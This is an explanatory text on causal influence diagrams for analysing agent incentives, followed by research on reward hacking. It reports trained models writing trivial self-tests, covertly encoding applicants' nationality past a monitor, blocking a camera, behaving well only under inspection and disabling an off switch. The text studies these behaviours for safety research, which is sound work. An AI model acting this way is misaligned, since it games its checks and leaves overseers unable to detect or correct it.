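Before training an agent, its designer can also use a causal diagram of the environment and objective to work out which behaviour the objective would reward. The developers of a recommendation system, for example, might want to know whether rewarding clicks also gives the system a reason to change its users' opinions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give simple tests for questions like this. The tests assume that the agent ends up with an optimal policy, so they don't depend on how it learns. The next section covers experiments on whether trained agents behave as the tests predict.

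### Adding decisions and utilities

A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent its utilities. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its utilities. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before it decides. No arrows leave a utility node. Hidden common causes are drawn as ordinary nodes that the agent doesn't observe, rather than as two-headed arrows.

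The structural version adds a function for every node except the decisions, and a probability distribution for the noise. The agent's policy supplies the functions for the decisions. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before.

For diagrams with one decision, Everitt and colleagues study four concepts:

| Concept | What it means for a variable X |
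|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could get more utility if it observed X before deciding |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision |
| Value of control | The agent could get more utility if it could also choose how X behaves |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision affects its utility by way of X |

Value of information and value of control come from decision analysis, which uses influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Both can overstate what shapes an agent's behaviour because they ignore what the agent can observe or influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. A pilot would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair, and a chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation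 even if it could not bring that about. The other two concepts take these limits into account.

### What the agent would want to know

In Everitt and colleagues' first example, a university uses a program to predict the grades of applicants. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade:

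race → high school → education → grade → accuracy.

Another arrow runs from the predicted grade, which is the decision, to accuracy. Gender has no effect on grades in this hypothetical group of students.

The test for value of information uses d-separation, which applies the path-blocking rules from the section on confounded records to every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A known variable blocks a path unless two arrows on the path point into it. A variable that two arrows on the path point into blocks the path unless the agent knows that variable or something it affects. If the known variables block every path between two other variables, they d-separate those two, and neither gives any further information about the other.

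To test whether a variable X can have value of information, the designer adds an arrow from X to the decision if there isn't one already. X can have value of information only if it is d-connected to at least one utility that the decision affects, given the decision and the agent's other observations. The test doesn't apply to variables that the decision influences, since the agent can't observe them before deciding.

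One path from gender to accuracy runs through the predicted grade, which blocks it. Another runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, and then through education to accuracy. The predicted grade doesn't block this path, because two arrows meet there, but high school does. Gender is therefore useless to the program. High school may be useful, because it has an open path to accuracy through education and grade.

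Here is a made-up example of how large these values could be. Suppose there are two schools, A and B, and two racial groups of equal size. School A takes 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Later, 90% of A's students get high grades, compared with 30% of B's.

| What the program sees | Predictions that are correct |
|---|---|
| Gender and high school | 80% |
| Gender, high school and race | 80% |
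| Gender only | 60% |
| Gender and race | 68% |

If a program uses only gender, adding high school as an input improves its performance by 20 percentage points. Adding race improves performance by 8 points when the program doesn't use high school, but makes no difference when it does.

### What the agent would respond to

Gender and high school are both inputs to the program, but only high school can be useful. The minimal reduction is the diagram without the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the value-of-information test. In the example, it lacks the arrow from gender to the predicted grade. A response incentive on a variable is possible if the minimal reduction contains a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from that variable to the decision.

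Race passes this test because a path runs from race through high school to the predicted grade. In the numerical example, the program predicts a high grade for students of school A and a low one for students of school B. If a student at school A had been of a different race, they might have gone to school B, and the program would then have predicted a low grade.

Matt Kusner and colleagues call such a prediction counterfactually unfair. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. A program could also use gender, but at least one optimal policy doesn't use it. The result doesn't cover suboptimal programs. For example, a program trained on few students could still pick up a chance correlation between gender and grades.

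Everitt and colleagues suggest removing high school from the program's inputs, which cuts the only useful path from race to the prediction. In the numerical example, accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, a drop that the diagram doesn't show. Race also gains value of information. If anything that revealed students' race later entered the inputs, using it would make the program's predictions more accurate. A designer who removes an input should therefore check the remaining ones for unexpected correlations with race.

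Some response incentives are desirable. For example, an agent should respond to its shutdown button. The test can show whether an optimal agent might respond to the button, but not whether it would respond by shutting down.

### What the agent would want to control

Suppose a player wins 1 point for correctly guessing the result of a fair coin toss. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses this game to show that information and control can be worth the same amount. With no information or control, the player scores 0.5 points on average. Seeing the coin before guessing, or being able to place it heads up, would raise the average to 1 point, so each is worth 0.5 points.

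The value of control for X is how much the best achievable utility rises when the agent can replace X's function as well as choose its own policy. A diagram is compatible with a positive value of control if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility. Using the minimal reduction rules out variables that could affect utility only through an observation the agent has no reason to use.

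An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent can influence X. The formal definition uses a counterfactual, U with the subscript X_d. This is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

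E(U_{X_d} | observations) ≠ E(U | observations)

for some decision d and some set of observations that can occur. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a non-technical account for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

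The test is whether the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility, or from the decision to X if X is itself the utility.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate all four concepts with Mr Jones, who reads the weather forecast, notices whether the newspaper has arrived, and decides whether to water his lawn. His utility is how green the grass is.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
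|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weather forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arrival of the newspaper | No | No | No | No |
| Greenness of the grass | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes |

Mr Jones would like to control the weather but can't. He would also benefit from controlling the forecast, because he could make it more accurate.

### Clicks and opinions

In Everitt and colleagues' other example, a program chooses a series of posts to show a user, based on a model of the user's original opinions. Its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks in turn. Every variable in this diagram can have positive value of control, even the user's original opinions, which the program can't change. Only clicks and the influenced opinions pass the test for an instrumental control incentive. The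 path that matters is

posts → influenced opinions → clicks.

Suppose the program can show balanced or polarising posts. Polarising posts are slightly less appealing in themselves, which lowers the chance of a click by 10 percentage points. But they also polarise the user, and polarised users click more often on everything, which adds 30 percentage points. The table shows the two effects separately.

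| Posts shown | Opinions the user would have after | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced posts | 40% |
| Polarising | Polarising posts | 60% |
| Polarising | Balanced posts | 30% |
| Balanced | Polarising posts | 70% |

The program can bring about only the first two rows, so it chooses polarising posts. The third row gives the expected utility in the definition. If the program still showed polarising posts but opinions developed as though the user had seen balanced ones, the chance of a click would fall from 60% to 30%. Influenced opinions therefore have an instrumental control incentive.

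The fourth row is relevant to whether the program intends to polarise users. Under Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition, as Carey restates it, the program intends to change opinions if a policy that is normally worse would do at least as well as the chosen one when the effect on opinions is guaranteed. If the user were going to become polarised anyway, balanced posts would do better (70% against 60%), so by this definition the program shows polarising posts in order to change opinions. Carey proves that this kind of intent has the same test on the diagram as an instrumental control incentive.

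Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the program's utility to predicted clicks. A separate model of the user's original preferences predicts how often the user would click on each post. In the new diagram, the posts still affect the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the utility. With the numbers above, balanced posts score 40% and polarising posts 30%, so the program chooses balanced ones. It still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still chooses posts that suit the user.

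This works only if the model predicts how the original user would behave. If earlier posts had changed the opinions of the users in its training data, its predictions could include the effect the designers wanted to remove. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on posts offered individually.

The new objective removes a reason to change opinions, but opinions can still change as a side effect. If polarising posts had also appealed more to users with their original opinions, the program would still have shown those posts and polarised people. Carey's concept of an impact incentive covers such cases. An impact incentive is present when every optimal policy moves a variable away from its value under some baseline policy. The diagram allows one if the decision affects both the variable and some utility, even by separate paths. Influenced opinions still meet this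 condition after the redesign.

### Why a path is not yet an incentive

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. A sound test rules out an incentive only if no system with the given diagram has it. A complete test rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the diagram alone. When a complete test finds a path, at least one system with that diagram has the incentive, though the designer's own system may not. Everitt and colleagues say that such a diagram "admits" the incentive.

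The completeness proof for instrumental control incentives shows how weak this conclusion is. For any diagram with a path from the decision through X to a utility, the proof uses a simple model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under the decision 0, the utility would be 0. This proves that the diagram is compatible with an incentive, but the functions in a real recommendation system are different, so the system may not have that incentive.

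Even a real incentive may be too weak to affect behaviour. Suppose polarised users clicked only 1 percentage point more often, instead of 30. Balanced posts would then get clicks 40% of the time and polarising ones 31%, so the program would choose balanced posts. It would still have an instrumental control incentive on opinions under the formal definition, because balanced posts shown to a polarised user would get clicks 41% of the time. Here the program chooses polarising posts only if their effect on opinions adds more than 10 points to the click rate, and the diagram is the same whether or not it does.

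Carey writes that the tests can rule out incentives but can't confirm them, and that nobody has yet established how often a system has the incentives its diagram allows. The strength of an incentive is also hard to measure, because no user can see polarising posts while their opinions develop as if they had seen balanced ones. An experiment therefore can't directly produce the third row of the table, and the answer depends on assumptions about the model's functions, as it did for the hindsight questions in an earlier section.

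The tests are therefore most useful when they find no path, but that finding is only as reliable as the diagram. If gender affected grades through a route the designer had left out, such as choice of subject, gender would help predict grades and the program would have an incentive to respond to it. The arrows around the agent are often easy to get right because designers choose its inputs and objective themselves, but it is much harder to know how posts change opinions.

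### Why the arrows must be causal

A diagram can describe all of an agent's data correctly and still give the wrong incentives. In an example from Carey, an agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, and W always copies D. The utility could come from either of two functions:

| | U = W + D | U = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if the agent chooses 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility if the agent chooses 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Utility if the agent chooses 1 and someone sets W to 0 | 1 | 2 |
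| Instrumental control incentive on W | Yes | No |

The two systems produce the same data under every policy, so a record of the agent's decisions and rewards isn't enough to tell them apart. Their data differ only when someone intervenes on W. Similarly, a record of posts, opinions and clicks isn't enough to tell whether opinions affect clicks or merely change alongside them.

The direction of causation also matters. Suppose an agent bases its decision on W, and W always equals another variable, Y. Changing Y changes the decision if Y causes W, but not if W causes Y. Value of information is the only one of the four concepts for which direction doesn't matter, because it depends only on what the agent could learn from a variable, and correlation is enough for that.

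### From one decision to many

All four tests are for diagrams with a single decision, but most reinforcement learning involves many. One solution is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision. In the earlier shop example, the decision node would be the ordering policy, and a path would run from it through tomorrow's stock to tomorrow's profit. The agent would therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the stock, which is what the owner wants. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that this approach works only with a single agent and doesn't show which of the agent's decisions an incentive belongs to.

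The alternative is to study one decision at a time and hold the policy for the others fixed, but the result can then depend on that policy. Carey gives the example of a lock that opens only when two dials both show 9. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever it does next. Every optimal policy sets the first dial to 9, so the incentive exists under all optimal policies but not under all policies.

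Despite this dependence, the tests can still safely rule incentives out. Carey proves that if the diagram fails the test for a response, impact or instrumental control incentive when the other decisions are treated as ordinary variables, then the decision being analysed doesn't have that incentive, whatever policies the other decisions follow.

In 2022, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues found a complete test for value of information in diagrams where a single agent makes several decisions. The test requires that the agent forget only what is no longer useful to it. This requirement fails if, for example, two decisions affect the same utility and the agent can't see either one when making the other. Carey extended the results to some diagrams that fail the requirement, but there was still no complete test for all of them in 2024.

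With several agents, more information can make an agent worse off, because an opponent who knows the agent has it may play more cautiously. Agents that react to each other's policies can also influence one another in ways that the diagram's arrows don't show.

### When the drawing hides the incentive

A designer also has to decide what counts as the agent. Carey's example is a Q-learner, which picks the action with the highest estimated value. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is the reward, a path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, so the next state has an instrumental control incentive. If the agent is only the part that picks the action and its utility is the estimate, the next state is not on a path from the action to the utility, so the diagram shows no such incentive. The program and its effects on the world are the same in both cases.

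Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same problem in actor-critic methods, in which one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's objective is a high score, and the critic's is to predict the reward. Training leads the actor to behave as though it wanted to control the state, but the test shows no instrumental control incentive for the actor, so a designer who relied on this diagram would be falsely reassured.

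*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) addresses the actor-critic puzzle by asking when a group of agents counts as a single agent. The paper treats a group as one agent if we can predict what it does by assuming that its members' joint actions are rational and goal-directed. It also uses this approach to measure how far different voting systems make a group act as one agent.

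### Finding the decisions by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find the decision and utility nodes by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change it if customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

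Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares, with cheese at one end. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it sometimes slips the other way.

| Chance of moving in the chosen direction | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
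| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that has learned about each change will choose right in the first case and left in the other two. To record this, Kenton and colleagues add a node for each variable's causal mechanism. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Change one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and record which other mechanisms respond. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese.
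2. For each response, cut the changed variable off from its effects and see whether the response persists. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring about the ice, so position is only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so there is nothing to cut, and the policy still responds to where the cheese is.
3. Cut the responding variable off from its own effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, its policy stops responding to the cheese.

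If a response persists in step 2 but disappears in step 3, we can identify a decision and a utility. In this example, the decision is the mouse's choice and the utility is getting the cheese.

The procedure can also show when the tests for a single decision are safe to use. According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, they are safe as long as no other mechanism adapts to the change being considered. An opponent who changes strategy when the agent gains information would violate this condition.

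Under this definition, whether something counts as an agent depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only together with its design process. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

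Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any possible way, and to let the agents learn about the change before measuring their response. Such experiments may be possible in a small simulator, where they are easy to run, but they are hardly possible in a company or a social network.

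*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the more basic objection that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. In its example, the causal structure is the same as the mouse's but no variables are marked as mechanisms, and the procedure finds no agent. Carey also acknowledges that the result depends on which variables are marked as mechanisms. A designer unsure whether to draw the whole Q-learner or only its action-picking part would still have to make that choice before the procedure could give an answer.

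## Whether trained agents follow the incentives the diagrams show

A path in a causal influence diagram shows only that an optimal agent could have an incentive. Researchers can check whether the path predicts behaviour by training agents with two methods, only one of which has the path in its diagram. Most of these experiments concern reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want.

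The most detailed tests are in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which studies multi-step reward hacks. These hacks need at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a program that writes its own exam can make the exam trivial and then pass it. Such hacks can be hard for an overseer to spot because each step may look harmless.

### Crediting an action only with its own step

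Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

immediate reward + expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. It can come from a person, a hand-written rule or a model trained to imitate human judgement. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can recognise how each step is useful.

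Suppose a program writes tests for a coding problem, then writes code and gets a score for the share of its own tests that the code passes. An overseer also gives a small reward for correct tests. With made-up numbers, the credit for writing the tests is:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
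| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA ignores the next step, so it favours thorough ones.

The path test from the previous section gives the same answer. Under ordinary training, every later state lies on a path from the action to a later reward, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on all of those states. Under MONA, the only utilities are the current reward and approval. No path through a later state leads to either of them, so an optimal agent has no control incentive on later states. It can still have an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is, so MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the coding example, the agent could write code that looks up the expected answer to each test.

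### Writing tests and judging loans

Farquhar and colleagues tried the coding task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. The model wrote ten tests and then a solution. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards writing the tests.

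After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had begun to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten training runs per method. Both models tried cheating strategies during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

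The model could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers artificially created room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They acknowledge that this instruction probably affected what it explored.

In the second task, the same kind of model first summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the synthetic data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

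The MONA model reached roughly this limit, and the ordinarily trained model exceeded it. Neither triggered the monitor much. The ordinarily trained model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. The correct answer in the data was to accept a Welsh applicant, and the model described that applicant's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the old correct answer, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't change.

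The incentive explains why the model used nationality, but not why it did so covertly. The monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. The researchers suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it found the hidden signal first.

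### Blocking the camera

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole for 1 point each. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents trained with PPO:

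| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Failed the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The approval in this comparison was ideal, because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task as intended. In a version without neural networks, they added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Looking further ahead made hacking more common but helped the agent finish the task when approval was poor. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. But a designer would have to find that horizon, which is difficult if nobody can detect the hacking.

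### Approval that lets the outcome back in

The path test also predicts when MONA should fail. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. This adds a new path:

summary → fixed model's decision → approval.

The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed model responded to it. Training was still short-sighted, so the hacking came back through the approval. This is some of the best evidence for the diagrams, because the behaviour returned when the researchers restored a path.

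A designer could easily overlook such a path. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who uses a prediction market to judge loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

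Heath tested approval from simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or hacking. In the best reported run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

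### What short-sighted training costs

In theory, good approval can make up for a short horizon. If the approval equals the value an expert's policy would achieve from the next state, an agent that perfectly optimises MONA's objective does at least as well as the expert.

But an overseer can approve of a good move only if they see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They expect an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move.

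The experiments don't show how much MONA would reduce performance in useful work. In all three tasks, the extra reward that ordinary training found came from behaviour the designers didn't want, so MONA's lower measured reward was no real loss. In the coding task, its solutions were better. It would be fairer to measure the loss on tasks where the outcome reward is accurate and the best strategies are hard to foresee.

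In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most hacking. Shah and Farquhar (2026) argue in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that approval keeps the method competitive because agents can still carry out long plans whose benefits the overseer recognises. This is plausible for ordinary coding, but less plausible for research where nobody knows which approach will work.

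### One reward, four learning algorithms

MONA changes what training optimises. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) kept the task and rewards the same and changed only the learning algorithm. They studied cases where the action an agent carries out can differ from the one its policy chose, for example because a supervisor overrides it.

In their main test, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. In each, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

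| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. The environment also reverses the agent's choice between reality and the simulation 10% of the time.

The four algorithms differ in what they assume about the next action. Q-learning assumes the agent will be free to take the best one. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would choose, and empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out. Evolution strategies make no such assumption and instead try many policies, moving towards those that received the most reward. The expected rewards below follow from the payoffs.

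| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

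An honest agent that completed the task in both settings would earn 1.8. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies found the policy that behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw afterwards. Q-learning earned far less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider its policy arguably preferable because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

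The same split appeared in two gridworlds. In one, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. In the other, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank whisky that made their later actions mostly random, because they ignore interference with their actions even when it is harmful. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky.

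Langlois and Everitt explain these results by giving each algorithm its own diagram. In the environment, the supervisor's rule affects the action, but the diagram for Q-learning omits that arrow because the algorithm's update ignores the effect. Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best if nobody interfered, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A designer therefore has to draw the diagram of the problem that the learning algorithm effectively solves, which can't be identified from the reward alone.

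For some algorithms, nobody has worked out whether trained agents follow the incentives the diagrams show. In a further test with three slot machines, the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work. This gap is significant because Farquhar and colleagues used policy-gradient methods to train their language models.

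### Leaving one path out of the objective

MONA cuts every path through the future. A designer may want to cut only some of them, such as those through a user's opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They score each action a by

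the utility if the agent takes a but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action.

In the earlier example of balanced and polarising posts, if balanced posts are the default, this gives the same scores as rewarding predicted clicks, so the agent chooses balanced posts. The designer can estimate the default course of events by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how opinions normally change, or assuming that opinions stay the same.

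In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its calculation assumes the person stays on the path. The objective removes the incentive to push, but the agent will take the short way if the person ends up in the river by accident, even if the agent caused the accident by a random move.

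Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also used an existing simulation of recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful, which favours systems that make their users predictable. The researchers changed the selection score to leave out the recommenders' effect on users' preferences.

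Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They didn't affect how often users came back, which was something the designers were happy for the system to influence. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommenders also tend to show people the same topics repeatedly, which changes their preferences even when the system has no incentive to change them.

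The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Stability is hard to prove, and it did not hold in the simulation. The score is also a counterfactual, which experiments generally can't determine except for effects within a single step. The designer therefore needs a good simulator, and none exists for real people's opinions.

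Other researchers study the same incentive in systems trained on people's responses. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues work on measuring the preference changes that recommenders cause and penalising them directly. Farquhar and colleagues cite *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and colleagues, 2024) as a demonstration of reward hacking in language models. Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty on change also discourages side effects, but someone has to decide which changes in a person's preferences are bad.

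### Rewards that an agent can change

An agent can also raise its reward by interfering with how its designers calculate it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, distinguish three forms of such reward tampering: rewriting the program that computes the reward, influencing the people whose feedback trains it, and falsifying the information it receives. In the first form, the dangerous path is

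action → later reward function → later reward.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel and can deliver one parcel an hour for ten hours. It could instead spend the first hour rewriting its reward function to give 100 points an hour. If the new function scores the remaining nine hours, tampering earns 900 points instead of 10. If the robot scores its plans by the original function, tampering earns at most 9 points because it takes an hour away from deliveries.

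The second way of scoring, current-reward-function optimisation, cuts the arrow from the later reward function to the utility. Its drawback is that the robot's plans can change whenever its owner changes the function, and the robot has no incentive to find out what its owner would really want. Another solution makes the reward depend on something the agent can't influence, such as the owner's original wishes. That gives the agent a reason to learn about those wishes, but it has to infer them from evidence because nobody can observe them directly.

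Everitt and colleagues found that several such solutions, which others had developed without causal diagrams, all work by removing an arrow from the diagram. This helps designers compare their assumptions, but Everitt and colleagues analysed optimal agents and did not test trained ones. Camera Dropbox is the closest of the experiments here, since blocking the camera falsifies the information that the episode's ending depends on.

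### When a model pursues something else

The path tests describe the best policy for a given objective, but training may not find that policy. Even perfect short-sighted optimisation doesn't rule out a multi-step hack, because the first step may happen to bring high reward by itself. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

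A more serious limit is that a trained model may have goals that its current training doesn't reward. It could have acquired them in earlier training and would still have them in a task whose own diagram looks safe. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with such a "character" might carry out multi-step hacks under MONA.

There is some evidence that one kind of reward hacking can lead to others. Heath cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues found that language models can progress from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to subtler forms of reward tampering. This may be because a model trained on many tasks learns to seek reward in general, which works in all of them.

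If that explanation is right, what a model pursues does depend on what its training rewarded, as the diagrams assume. But a diagram of one task could miss the most important influence on the model's behaviour. A model that learned to please graders in many other tasks may try to do so in this one, even if training on this task alone would not have taught it to.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that MONA is meant only to stop reinforcement learning from encouraging multi-step hacks, not to guarantee good behaviour. To test this separately from what an agent happens to explore, they started PPO in Camera Dropbox with a policy that always hacked, then continued training with MONA. The agent stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

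This supports the reply, since the change in training removed an existing habit. But the approval in that test came from a policy that did the task properly, so it rewarded the agent for going straight to the hole. Removing the reward for a hack doesn't by itself penalise it. If a model already has the habit and the overseer can't tell the hack from good work, training may leave the habit in place. Farquhar and colleagues ran the unlearning test only in the gridworld, where approval was higher for good work than for the hack, and not on a language model that had learned to hack elsewhere.
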